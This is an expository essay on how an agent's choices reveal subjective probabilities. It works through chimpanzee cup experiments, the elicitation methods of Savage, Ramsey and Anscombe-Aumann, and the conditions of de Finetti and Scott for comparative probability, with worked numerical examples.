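# When do an agent's choices fit probability theory, and what does it mean to fit it approximately?

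## The question and the notions it needs

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they do not know what their actions will lead to. One of its oldest ideas is that an agent's choices show how likely it considers different events. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine, and it does not have to be able to state its opinions.

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), an experimenter puts a grape under one of two upturned cups, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen, and a chimpanzee picks a cup. The grape is equally good under either cup, so picking the left cup is some evidence that the chimpanzee treats the grape as more likely to be there. An agent's plausibility judgment about an event is how likely it treats the event as being, whether or not its judgments obey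 probability theory.

The experimenter then pulls the other cup away, puts half a grape in its place and lets the chimpanzee choose again, between the cup it picked and the half grape it can see. The nine chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11% of trials when they had watched the hiding and about 53% when they had not (averages of the individual rates that Jones and Call list). In a second experiment the screen was always there and only the number of cups varied. Ten chimpanzees took the half grape in roughly a tenth of trials with one cup and 37% with two. *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task* reports that, with up to four cups, apes also took a safe reward more often as the chance of finding the hidden one fell. When they searched without having seen the hiding, they found the reward in 47%, 31% and 24% of trials with two, three and four cups, which is about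 what guessing would give.

Such findings raise the question of what a single pick reveals about an agent's plausibility judgments, and the further question of when many picks together fit the rules of probability. Answering the first does not settle the second. Suppose only two of three places are open to search at a time, and the agent picks left over middle, middle over right, and right over left. Each pick alone can be read as a sound plausibility judgment, but no three numbers can be ordered this way, so no assignment of probabilities to the three places can account for all three picks.

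### States, events, outcomes and acts

The vocabulary comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a way the world might be, described with nothing relevant left out. An event is a set of states. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is what the agent gets, which can include anything it cares about, such as money, health or the approval of friends. An act assigns an outcome to each state. With three cups and one grape, the table has a column for each state and a row for each act.

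| Act | Grape under left cup | Grape under middle cup | Grape under right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | whole grape | nothing | nothing |
| Search middle | nothing | whole grape | nothing |
| Search right | nothing | nothing | whole grape |
| Take the half grape | half grape | half grape | half grape |

The event that the grape is not under the left cup contains two of the three states.

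How finely to divide the states depends on the problem. If all that matters is whether the one brown egg in a dozen is rotten, two states are enough. If every egg matters, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, and "the brown egg is rotten" is an event containing 2,048 of them. Adding states can also represent uncertainty about what an act will lead to. In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, into the same bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage uses four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet.

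Outcomes must also be described fully enough that news about the world doesn't change which ones a person prefers. Someone going on a picnic might want a bathing suit more than a tennis racket, and reverse that on learning that there will be no water nearby. For Savage, the outcomes here are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a racket and nobody to play with, rather than owning the racket. The person's preference between those outcomes doesn't change with the news. Finally, an act can be a whole plan. "Search left, then swap for the half grape if the middle cup proves empty" is one act, because it gives an outcome in every state.

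### Choice and preference

Savage loosely defines preferring one act to another as being disposed to choose it if those two were the only acts available. An agent weakly prefers *f* to *g* if it ranks *f* at least as high as *g*. It strictly prefers *f* to *g* if it does not also weakly prefer *g* to *f*, and is indifferent between them if it does. A preference ranking is complete if, for any two acts, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It is transitive if, whenever the agent weakly prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, it also weakly prefers *f* to *h*.

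A choice is one act taken from one menu on one occasion, so it covers much less than a full ranking of acts. Three states and three outcomes allow 3³ = 27 acts, including odd ones such as "a whole grape if it is under the left cup, half a grape otherwise". A full ranking covers all 351 pairs of these acts. A choice from the four acts in the table gives evidence about at most three pairs, each made up of the chosen act and one of the others.

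A single choice does not show how the agent ranks the remaining options, and asking again may not help. Savage imagines a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen and received the swim, offering him a shower or a beer means offering a swim and a shower or a swim and a beer, which is a different question. W. Allen Wallis suggested a solution to Savage. The man ranks all three options, the investigator draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. It is then in his interest to rank them honestly, provided that the draw does not change what he wants and that he does not consider any of the three possible pairs practically impossible to draw.

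Even between the options on offer, a pick may not reveal a preference. A chimpanzee that saw nothing may go for the left cup without having any view about left and right. Savage's remedy is to attach a small bonus to one of the acts, since an indifferent agent should go wherever the bonus is. He admitted that this partly begs the question, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus, but he liked asking the person to introspect even less. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, discusses a further possibility, that the agent finds two options incomparable. Someone torn between life as a doctor and life as a rock star may think neither better and yet not think them equally good. That person will still end up in some career, and an observer who sees only the career cannot tell whether the person preferred it.

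Repeating the trial helps, but an agent's choices may vary from one trial to the next, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose that the reward is on the left in 70% of trials and on the right in 30%. Always going left wins 70% of the time. Many experimenters have reported "probability matching", in which the subject goes left in about 70% of trials and right in the rest, and so wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The subject's overall frequencies fit the reading that it treats left as more likely, but the roughly 30% of its choices that go right do not. Researchers dispute how common this behaviour is. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) drew that conclusion for both adult humans and Guinea baboons from four experiments.

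Consistent choices can also be misleading if the agent is responding to something other than likelihood. The review *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* describes a standard test in which the experimenter draws one item, unseen, from each of two mixed populations of food and lets the animal take one of the two. Suppose one jar holds 20 peanuts among 100 items and the other holds 4 among 5. An animal that goes by proportions takes the draw from the second jar, where the chance of a peanut is 0.8 rather than 0.2, while an animal that goes by the number of peanuts takes the draw from the first. If the jar with more peanuts had also held the higher proportion, both animals would have taken the draw from that jar.

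### Probability, conditional probability and expected utility

Savage observed that almost everyone agrees on the mathematics of probability, and that the disagreement is over what the numbers mean. Objectivists take them to describe repeatable processes such as coin tosses, so a one-off claim has no probability, or only a probability of 0 or 1. On what Savage called the necessary view, they measure how strongly one proposition logically supports another. On the personalist view, they measure how confident a particular individual is, and two reasonable individuals with the same evidence may differ. Inferring probabilities from an agent's choices belongs with the personalist view. A personal probability, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, is usually called a "credence".

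For a finite set of states, a probability function *p* gives each event a number under three axioms:

- No number is negative: *p*(E) ≥ 0. For the grape, say, *p*(left) = 0.5, *p*(middle) = 0.3 and *p*(right) = 0.2.
- The event containing every state gets 1. Here 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.
- If E and F have no state in common, *p*(E or F) = *p*(E) + *p*(F). So *p*(left or middle) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

With three cups there are eight events, including the empty event, and the probabilities of the three states determine the probabilities of all eight. An agent breaks the axioms if it has a credence of 0.5 that the grape is under the left cup and 0.6 that it is not, since the two should add up to 1.

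Conditional probability describes how likely one event is on the supposition that another holds. For *p*(F) greater than 0,

*p*(E | F) = *p*(E and F) / *p*(F).

Given that the grape is not under the middle cup, the probability that it is under the left one is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

Expected utility brings in what the agent wants. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better, and the expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers weighted by the probabilities of the states:

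EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(s) × *u*(*f*(s)), summed over all states s.

If a whole grape has utility 1, half a grape 0.4 and nothing 0, then searching the left cup has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. This is higher than 0.4 for the half grape, 0.3 for the middle cup and 0.2 for the right. If the three cups are equally likely to hold the grape, every search has an expected utility of about 0.33, so the half grape is the best choice. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by ten and adding three does not change the ranking of acts.

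Choices are also hard to interpret under the formula, because a single choice constrains belief and desire jointly without determining either. An agent that searches left and leaves the half grape may have a probability of 0.5 for the left cup and a utility of 0.4 for half a grape, but values of 0.9 and 0.8 would lead to the same choice.

None of this requires the agent to calculate anything. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, but not how the agent reaches that choice. A chimpanzee satisfies the principle if its choices maximise expected utility, whatever process produces them.

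### Why "approximately"

Frank Ramsey began the project of inferring probabilities and utilities from choices in 1926. Bruno de Finetti stated conditions on comparisons between events in 1931, and Savage proved a representation theorem in 1954. Such a theorem shows that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described by a probability, a utility function or both. Savage thought one could treat his conditions either as a prediction of how people behave or as a standard of consistency for correcting one's own decisions. He called them crude as a prediction and granted that behaviour often departs from them.

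The departures are easy to find. Neth retells an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) with two lotteries. The first gives a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second gives a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. The first lottery is at least as likely as the second to pay any given sum or more. The chance of at least $14 is 95% against 90%, the chance of at least $90 is 90% for both, and the chance of $96 is 90% against 85%. Most subjects chose the second lottery, which no one who prefers more money and maximises expected utility with these probabilities would do. Neth's other examples are the choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953, which fit no utility function, and the incomparable careers.

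Some of the rules are impossible for any finite reasoner to follow. An agent that fully met Savage's conditions would be certain of everything that logic alone settles, so it would know the ten-thousandth digit of π without calculating it. It would also have to choose in advance one plan for its whole life, covering every contingency. Savage called that ridiculous as a practical demand and pointed out that people cannot do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. He proposed applying the theory to small, artificially simple problems instead, but he had no general rule for choosing them.

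Even with only two cups, the chimpanzees' choices do not fit probability theory perfectly. In their last experiment, Jones and Call showed the chimpanzees what was under the cup they had not picked. If it was empty, the conditional probability that their own cup held the food was 1, and they took the smaller piece in only 13% of trials (again averaging the listed rates). If the food was there, the conditional probability was 0, and they took the smaller piece in 71% of trials but kept their own cup, which had to be empty, in the other 29%. The shift between the two conditions was large and in the right direction, and it was statistically clear in six of the nine animals when each was tested individually.

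An exact test puts these animals in the same class as an agent that picks at random, since both break the rules. Neth argues that breaking the rules doesn't show that a person lacks probabilities, since on learning that someone makes Allais's choices, we would hardly infer that she has no idea how likely rain is. His remedy is to require orderly preferences only among simple bets with two outcomes. Another remedy is to keep all the rules and measure how far the agent falls short of them. The two remedies can give different results, since an agent may satisfy Neth's weaker conditions perfectly and still be far from maximising expected utility.

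## Reading a plausibility judgment from a choice

A choice depends on the agent's wants as well as its plausibility judgments, so to infer the judgments, an observer has to hold the wants fixed or measure them separately. Decision theorists have developed several ways to do this. Some only rank events by plausibility, and others give each event a number.

### Savage's comparison

Savage kept the agent's wants fixed by placing the same two prizes on different events. A test act gives a better prize *b* if a named event happens and a worse prize *w* otherwise, such as "a dollar if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing". As Neth states Savage's definition, an agent treats event X as at least as likely as event Y if, for some pair of prizes where it strictly prefers *b* to *w*, it weakly prefers the test act on X to the test act on Y. The idea is that an agent wants the better prize to depend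 on the more likely event.

The two acts must carry the same prizes. Take a chimpanzee with a probability of 0.3 for the left cup and 0.5 for the right, and a utility of 0.4 for half a grape. It would still choose a possible whole grape on the left over a possible half grape on the right, because 0.3 × 1 is more than 0.5 × 0.4. With the same prizes on both events, the difference in expected utility is

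EU(bet on X) − EU(bet on Y) = (*p*(X) − *p*(Y)) × (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)).

The last factor is positive whenever *b* is the better prize, so changing the size of the prize can't reverse the gap in expected utility. For example, if *p*(X) is 0.4 and *p*(Y) is 0.3, and the agent gives one dollar a utility of 1 and two dollars a utility of 1.8, then doubling the prize from one dollar to two widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.18.

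Suppose an agent prefers to bet one dollar on X rather than Y, but two dollars on Y rather than X. The one-dollar choice implies that it treats X as more likely, and the two-dollar choice implies the opposite. Both comparisons count because the definition requires the preference to hold for at least one pair of prizes, so by that definition the agent treats X and Y as equally likely, although it was not indifferent in either choice. Neth, like Savage, therefore requires the order to be the same for every pair of prizes.

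To use Savage's comparison, all we need to know about the agent's utilities is which prize it prefers. The comparison also works for many agents who don't maximise expected utility. But it only ranks events by plausibility and doesn't give them numbers, and the ranking may not match any assignment of probabilities.

### Ramsey's ratio

Ramsey wanted a number. His method looks for an outcome *m*, somewhere between *b* and *w*, such that the agent is indifferent between *m* for certain and a test act on E. If the agent maximises expected utility, then

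*u*(*m*) = *p*(E) × *u*(*b*) + (1 − *p*(E)) × *u*(*w*).

Subtracting *u*(*w*) from both sides gives *u*(*m*) − *u*(*w*) = *p*(E) × (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)), and dividing gives

*p*(E) = (*u*(*m*) − *u*(*w*)) / (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)).

Suppose Ann is indifferent between $56.25 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If her utility is proportional to the money, her probability for rain is 0.5625. If her utility is the square root of the money, so that each extra dollar matters less to her than the last, her probability is √56.25 / √100 = 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. Her indifference fits both probabilities, so Ramsey had to find an agent's utilities before her probabilities. But finding utilities from her choices among bets seems circular, because those choices also depend on her probabilities.

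Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs how Ramsey got out of it. He began by finding an event with a probability of one half, using nothing but a swap of prizes. Offer Ann $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If she is indifferent, and *p* is her probability for heads, then

*p* × *u*($100) + (1 − *p*) × *u*($0) = *p* × *u*($0) + (1 − *p*) × *u*($100),

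which rearranges to (2*p* − 1) × (*u*($100) − *u*($0)) = 0. She prefers $100 to nothing, so the second factor is not zero and *p* must be ½. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* make explicit, the step already presupposes that her probabilities for heads and for tails add up to 1.

With such a coin, Ramsey could compare differences in utility. If Ann is indifferent between "*w*₁ if heads, *w*₄ if tails" and "*w*₂ if heads, *w*₃ if tails", the equal weights cancel and *u*(*w*₁) + *u*(*w*₄) = *u*(*w*₂) + *u*(*w*₃). The step in utility from *w*₂ to *w*₁ is then as large as the step from *w*₄ to *w*₃. We can then build a scale by setting the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 1. If Ann is indifferent between $25 for certain and a toss for $100 or nothing, $25 has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between $56.25 for certain and a toss for $100 or $25,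 $56.25 has a utility of 0.75. Her indifference about the rain ticket now gives a probability of 0.75 for rain, without our having to guess how she values money.

Ramsey assumed that the agent can always find an outcome halfway in value between any two others, which requires infinitely many outcomes. Neth objects that an agent might distinguish only between a good outcome and a bad one and still have opinions about what is likely. Ramsey's method could never detect those opinions.

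The agent must also not care how the coin lands for its own sake. Ramsey called such a proposition "ethically neutral". In Elliott's restatement, P is ethically neutral if, for every outcome *w* that leaves P open, the agent is indifferent between *w*, *w* with P true, and *w* with P false. Elliott gives an example where the condition fails. The outcomes are having a puppy and having a kitten, and P is the proposition that puppies spread disease and kittens do not. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent values a safe puppy at 10, a disease-spreading puppy at 7 and a kitten at 6. If its probability for P were 0.8, it would be indifferent between getting a puppy if P is true and a kitten if P is false, and the reverse, since 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 and 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 both equal 6.8. Ramsey's test would give a probability of one half instead of 0.8.

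Philosophers dispute whether any proposition is ethically neutral. Howard Sobel's example is the proposition that Dan Quayle, the former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel doesn't care about this in itself, but he does care in worlds where he has bet money on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey compares worlds that differ only in whether the proposition is true, so every bet pays the same in both. This reply depends on Ramsey's assumption that the world breaks down into basic facts, each of which can vary while the others stay fixed. Elliott considers this assumption the more serious weakness. He also proves theorems in Ramsey's style that don't require ethically neutral propositions.

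Once Ramsey has the utilities, the event E no longer has to be neutral. He can include E in the better outcome and not-E in the worse one. If E is rain, *b* can be "$100 and rain" and *w* can be "nothing and no rain". He couldn't do this in the swap test, because an outcome that includes heads cannot be the prize for tails.

### Matching against known chances

An observer who has a device with known chances doesn't need the utility scale. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) distinguished roulette lotteries, whose chances everyone knows, from horse lotteries, whose prizes depend on a race. *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, a set of reading notes on their paper, describes a version in which the agent chooses between winning a prize if an event occurs and winning the same prize with a known chance *q*. The agent's probability for the event is the greatest lower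 bound of the values of *q* at which it prefers the known chance, which is the point where its preference switches.

At that point the agent is indifferent, and

*p*(E) × *u*(*b*) + (1 − *p*(E)) × *u*(*w*) = *q* × *u*(*b*) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(*w*),

so *p*(E) = *q* for any utilities at all, provided *b* is better than *w*. Economists call *q* the event's matching probability. Anscombe and Aumann also let each horse carry a roulette ticket as its prize, and assumed that the agent doesn't mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race. If the matching probabilities of three horses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tickets attached to them give a 40%, 70% and 10% chance of the best prize, an agent that meets their conditions values the package like a 43% chance of that prize (0.20 + 0.21 + 0.02).

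*Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) used the method on members of the general public. Each person chose between two boxes, each holding 100 purple and yellow balls, and won €15 if a ball of the winning colour was drawn from the chosen box. Box K had a known mix, at first 50 of each colour, and box U had an unknown one. If the person chose K, the next question offered a K with only 25 winning balls. If the person chose U, the next K had more winning balls. The questions continued until the person declared indifference or had answered six of them. The experimenters then took the midpoint of the remaining range.

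Here is how the procedure would go with exact halving if Ann's probability for a certain horse winning were 0.3.

| Known chance offered | Ann takes | Range left for the horse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | known chance | 0 to 0.5 |
| 25% | bet on the horse | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 37.5% | known chance | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 31.25% | known chance | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 28.125% | bet on the horse | 0.281 to 0.3125 |
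| 29.6875% | bet on the horse | 0.297 to 0.3125 |

Six answers leave a range 1/64 wide, with a midpoint of about 0.305.

### Counting equally likely cells

Matching takes it for granted that the agent accepts the stated chances. Savage's own route to numbers, which Neth adopts, relies only on test acts. Divide the states into *n* cells that the agent treats as equally likely. Let *k*(X, *n*) be the largest number of cells such that the agent treats X as at least as likely as that many cells together. Then

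*p*(X) = the limit of *k*(X, *n*) / *n* as *n* grows.

Neth compares this to measuring the area of a shape by laying finer and finer grids over it and counting squares. Suppose the cells are the possible sequences of repeated coin tosses, and Ann treats them all as equally likely. One toss gives two cells, and since her probability for the horse is 0.3, she thinks it is less likely to win than either cell is to occur, so the count is 0. With two tosses the count is 1 of 4, with six it is 19 of 64, or 0.297, and with ten it is 307 of 1,024, or 0.2998. When the count is *k* of *n* cells, her probability lies between *k*/*n* and (*k* + 1)/*n*. At 64 cells, this is the same range as after six matching questions.

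An experimenter can use Ramsey's swap again to check that two cells are equally likely. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, calls two events exchangeable when the agent is indifferent to swapping their outcomes, and assigns each a probability of ½ if exactly one of them must happen. If Ann doesn't care whether her prize depends on tomorrow's temperature being above or below 18 degrees, each side gets ½. If she is also indifferent to swapping prizes among four ranges divided at 15, 18 and 21 degrees, each range gets ¼, and the probability of "above 20 degrees" is between ¼ and ½.

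The limit exists only if the agent can make ever finer distinctions. Savage's condition is that whenever the agent treats X as more likely than Z, the states can be partitioned into finitely many cells, each so unlikely that the agent still treats X as more likely than Z combined with that cell. He argued that enough tosses of a coin would always provide such a partition, even if the agent considered the coin biased. No finite set of states meets the condition. Neth regards it as a structure condition, which makes measurement possible but is not a requirement of rationality.

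### What each method needs, and where it goes wrong

| Method | Outcomes needed | Events needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's comparison | two, one better than the other | the events to compare | an order |
| Ramsey's ratio | a fine gradation, with utilities | an ethically neutral event of probability ½ | a number |
| Matching | two, one better than the other | a device whose chances the agent accepts | a number |
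| Counting cells | two, one better than the other | ever finer partitions into equally likely cells | a number, as a limit |

Neth thinks that Ramsey's ratio requires the agent to distinguish degrees of value about as finely as the counting method requires it to distinguish degrees of likelihood. The counting method has the advantage that it works even if the agent's other preferences are quite irrational.

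Curved utility for money distorts Ramsey's ratio if the observer treats dollars as utility. In Ann's case, it turned 0.75 into 0.5625. It cancels out in the other methods because they use the same two prizes throughout. Experimenters who want to pay graded rewards can pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that each additional percentage point adds the same expected utility. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, tested this procedure on beliefs after finding that it worked robustly for a single task with known chances.

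A stake in the event is harder to remove. Suppose Ann owns the horse, and a win would make her rich enough to halve what $100 is worth to her. If $100 is otherwise worth 1, betting on the horse has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A known chance *q* of winning $100 can pay out whether or not the horse wins, so it is worth *q* × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.85*q*. She is indifferent at *q* of about 0.18, well below her actual probability of 0.3. Savage's comparison and the counting method have the same problem, because they also assume that a prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens.

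Ramsey's remedy of writing the event into the outcomes would work in principle, but somebody would have to offer Ann a coin toss between "the horse wins and you get $100" and "the horse loses and you get nothing", so the coin would have to decide the race. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who could persuade the subject that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty". Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who came to believe this would have drastically changed her beliefs before the measurement began. Elliott reports Richard Bradley's suggestion to ask people to choose as if the options were real. That may help, but hypothetical choices performed poorly when Dimmock and colleagues compared hypothetical with real payments.

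Matching has its own problem, because many people dislike unknown chances. Most people prefer box K to box U when purple wins, and also when yellow wins. Someone might match purple from box U at 0.4 and yellow at 0.4 too. If these were the person's probabilities, they would leave 0.2 for a ball of neither colour, but the person knows there is no such ball. Dimmock and colleagues instead build on a proposal by Soo Hong Chew and Jacob Sagi, in which the person assigns 0.5 to each colour but gives less weight to a 0.5 from an unknown box than to a 0.5 from a known one. On this reading, the gap between 0.5 and 0.4 measures the person's attitude to unknown chances, not a belief. Matches can also be higher than the probabilities a person assigns. Dimmock and colleagues found that people's matches tend to move towards 50–50, so people overvalue bets on unlikely events. Someone who matched each colour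 in an unknown ten-colour box at 0.14 would have matches totalling 1.4.

The symmetry of the colours justifies the 0.5 here. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) point out that natural events usually lack this symmetry, so if someone matches rain at 0.4, the observer can't tell how much of that is belief. Counting cells with a coin has the same problem, because Ann still has to compare a race with a coin, and she may be happier betting on one than on the other. Baillon's swaps stay within a single source of uncertainty, such as tomorrow's temperature, and he found no distortion from people's preferences among sources in his experiment.

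### From a few choices to an interval

With only a few choices to go on, these methods give a range for a probability rather than an exact number. Suppose a chimpanzee is certain that one of three cups hides a grape, and searches the left cup rather than the middle or the right. If its judgments fit a probability assignment, *p*(left) can be anything from ⅓ to 1, because the largest of three numbers that add up to 1 is at least ⅓. If it also chooses the left cup over a guaranteed half grape with a utility of 0.4, *p*(left) is at least 0.4. If it then gives up the left cup for a device that it knows produces a whole grape 60% of the time, *p*(left) is at most 0.6. Together, these choices put *p*(left) between 0.4 and 0.6. If the observer knew only that half a grape has a utility between 0.3 and 0.5, the lower limit would fall back to ⅓.

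The width of the interval depends on which options were available. If Ann takes the rain ticket over $49 but takes $64 over the ticket, and her utility is the square root of the money, her probability for rain is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the only sums offered had been $25 and $100, the same pattern of choices would have put it between 0.5 and 1.

An observer who reads every pick as a preference can also get an interval that is too narrow. If Ann has a definite probability and is indifferent at one question, this does little harm, because either answer leaves the true value at the edge of the range. A mistaken answer does more harm. If her probability is 0.7 and she mistakenly picks the known chance at the opening 50% question, the procedure will end between 0.484 and 0.5 even if she answers every later question correctly. She may also have no settled view about how the horse compares with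 any chance between 20% and 40%. If she is forced to choose, six answers will still leave a range only 1/64 wide, which could lie almost anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 and could move if she went through the questions again.

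## When comparisons between events fit a probability assignment

Savage's comparison gives an observer a ranking of events by plausibility. The ranking contains no numbers, but it may still match the order in which some probability function would put the events. Write X ≽ Y if the agent treats X as at least as likely as Y, and X ≻ Y if it treats X as more likely. A probability function *p* agrees with the ranking if, for every pair of events,

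*p*(X) ≥ *p*(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y.

### De Finetti's conditions

De Finetti looked for conditions on the ranking alone that would guarantee such a *p*. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists five:

- Non-triviality: the event containing every state is more likely than the empty event.
- Non-negativity: no event is less likely than the empty event.
- Completeness: for any two events, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
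- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Additivity: if Z has no state in common with X or with Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when (X or Z) ≽ (Y or Z).

Any ranking that agrees with a probability function meets all five. A ranking that meets all five is a qualitative probability.

The main condition is additivity. Suppose a grape is under one of three cups, and the agent would rather have a prize depend on the left cup than on the middle one. If both bets are changed to pay when the grape is under the right cup too, the agent should prefer "left or right" to "middle or right", because the change adds the same chance of winning to each bet. Probabilities follow the same rule, since adding *p*(right) to both sides of *p*(left) > *p*(middle) preserves the inequality.

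If the agent ranks left above middle, middle above right, and right above the empty event, de Finetti's conditions settle every other comparison among the eight events except the one between "left" and "middle or right". The conditions are enough to guarantee that some probability assignment fits this agent's ranking, because one exists for each way the agent can make that comparison. If it ranks "left" higher, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for left, middle and right agree with its ranking. If it ranks "left" lower, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 agree, and if it ranks the two equally, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 agree.

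An observer who infers the ranking from choices among bets must make sure that the bets are free. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie 2025) describes a market in tickets on where a champion archer's first arrow to hit the target will land. Each ticket pays a dollar if it wins. Prices imply a 77% chance of a bullseye, so a ticket on the rest of the target costs 23 cents. An agent who cares only about its average gain sees that the champion is drunk and gives the rest of the target a probability of 75%. Buying that ticket gains the agent 52 cents on average, while a ticket that is certain to pay costs a dollar and gains nothing. The agent would therefore choose the ticket on the rest of the target over the certain one, which would seem to rank "the rest of the target" above the event containing every state. No qualitative probability does that, but the agent has broken no rule, because at market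 prices its choices depend on how far its probabilities exceed the prices, not on how high the probabilities are.

### Five horses

De Finetti conjectured that, for any finite number of states, comparisons that meet his conditions fit some probability assignment. This is true for up to four states, but Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that with five states, comparisons can meet the conditions and still fit no probability assignment. Suppose five horses are running, and Ann makes four choices between free tickets that each pay a dollar.

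| Ann takes the ticket on | and turns down the ticket on |
|---|---|
| horse 4 | horse 1 or 3 |
| horse 2 or 3 | horse 1 or 4 |
| horse 1 or 5 | horse 3 or 4 |
| horse 1, 3 or 4 | horse 2 or 5 |

If a probability function agreed with her, with *p*₁ for horse 1 and so on, it would have to satisfy

*p*₄ > *p*₁ + *p*₃

*p*₂ + *p*₃ > *p*₁ + *p*₄

*p*₁ + *p*₅ > *p*₃ + *p*₄

*p*₁ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ > *p*₂ + *p*₅.

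The left sides add up to 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*p*₃ + 2*p*₄ + *p*₅, and so do the right sides, so the sum would have to be greater than itself. Likewise, whichever horse wins, the four tickets Ann took would pay the same total as the four she turned down, which is two dollars if the winner is 1, 3 or 4, and one dollar if it is 2 or 5.

De Finetti's conditions don't catch this. Together, additivity and transitivity allow us to add two comparisons, but only if the result is again a comparison between two events. If we add Ann's first two choices and cancel horses 3 and 4, which occur on both sides, we get horse 2 over horse 1 counted twice, and no event contains a horse twice. Any other two of her four choices lead to the same obstacle, with some horse left over twice on one side. The conflict appears only when we add up all four. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement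 Structures*, writes out a ranking that contains all four of Ann's choices and meets every one of de Finetti's conditions. From least to most likely, with 12 short for "horse 1 or 2 wins", its lower half runs

∅, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 4, 14, 23, 5, 123, 24, 34, 15, 124, 25.

The upper half consists of the complements of these events in reverse order, starting with 134. If Ann swapped only the two middle events, 25 and 134, her ranking would agree with a probability function, such as the one that gives the five horses 4, 10, 11, 16 and 24 chances out of 65.

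Even without the swap, Ann's ranking is close to fitting. Probabilities of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 out of 28 never put two events in the opposite order to hers, but they make the two events in each of her four choices equally probable, where she sees a difference. Such a probability function "almost agrees" with the ranking. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) reports that every qualitative probability without ties on five states almost agrees with some probability function, but that this is no longer true with six. Slinko and Marston Conder found 5,202 exceptions on six states by computer. Slinko explains that if no probability function even almost agrees with an agent's ranking, the agent's comparisons allow a sure loss. An agent can therefore pass all of de Finetti's tests and still accept a set of bets that loses in every state.

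### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found what was missing, and Dana Scott gave it a simpler form in 1964. The following statement is close to the one by van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*. Take two lists of events of the same length, X₁, …, Xₘ and Y₁, …, Yₘ, in which repeats are allowed. Suppose that every state belongs to as many of the X's as of the Y's. Then

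if Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every *i*, also Yᵢ ≽ Xᵢ for every *i*.

Konek reasons that the same number of X's and Y's will turn out true whatever happens, so the agent cannot treat every X as at least as likely as its partner and some X as more likely than its partner. Ann's tickets violate the condition with lists of length four.

Scott's theorem states that, on a finite set of states, a ranking agrees with a probability function if and only if it meets Scott's condition, non-triviality, non-negativity and completeness. Transitivity and additivity follow from these conditions, so they don't have to be assumed separately. For transitivity, suppose X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z but Z ≻ X. The lists "X, Y, Z" and "Y, Z, X" contain the same events, so Scott's condition rules this out. For additivity, suppose Z has no state in common with X or Y. Each state then occurs equally often in the lists "X, (Y or Z)" and "Y, (X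 or Z)", so the agent cannot have X ≽ Y and also treat "Y or Z" as more likely than "X or Z".

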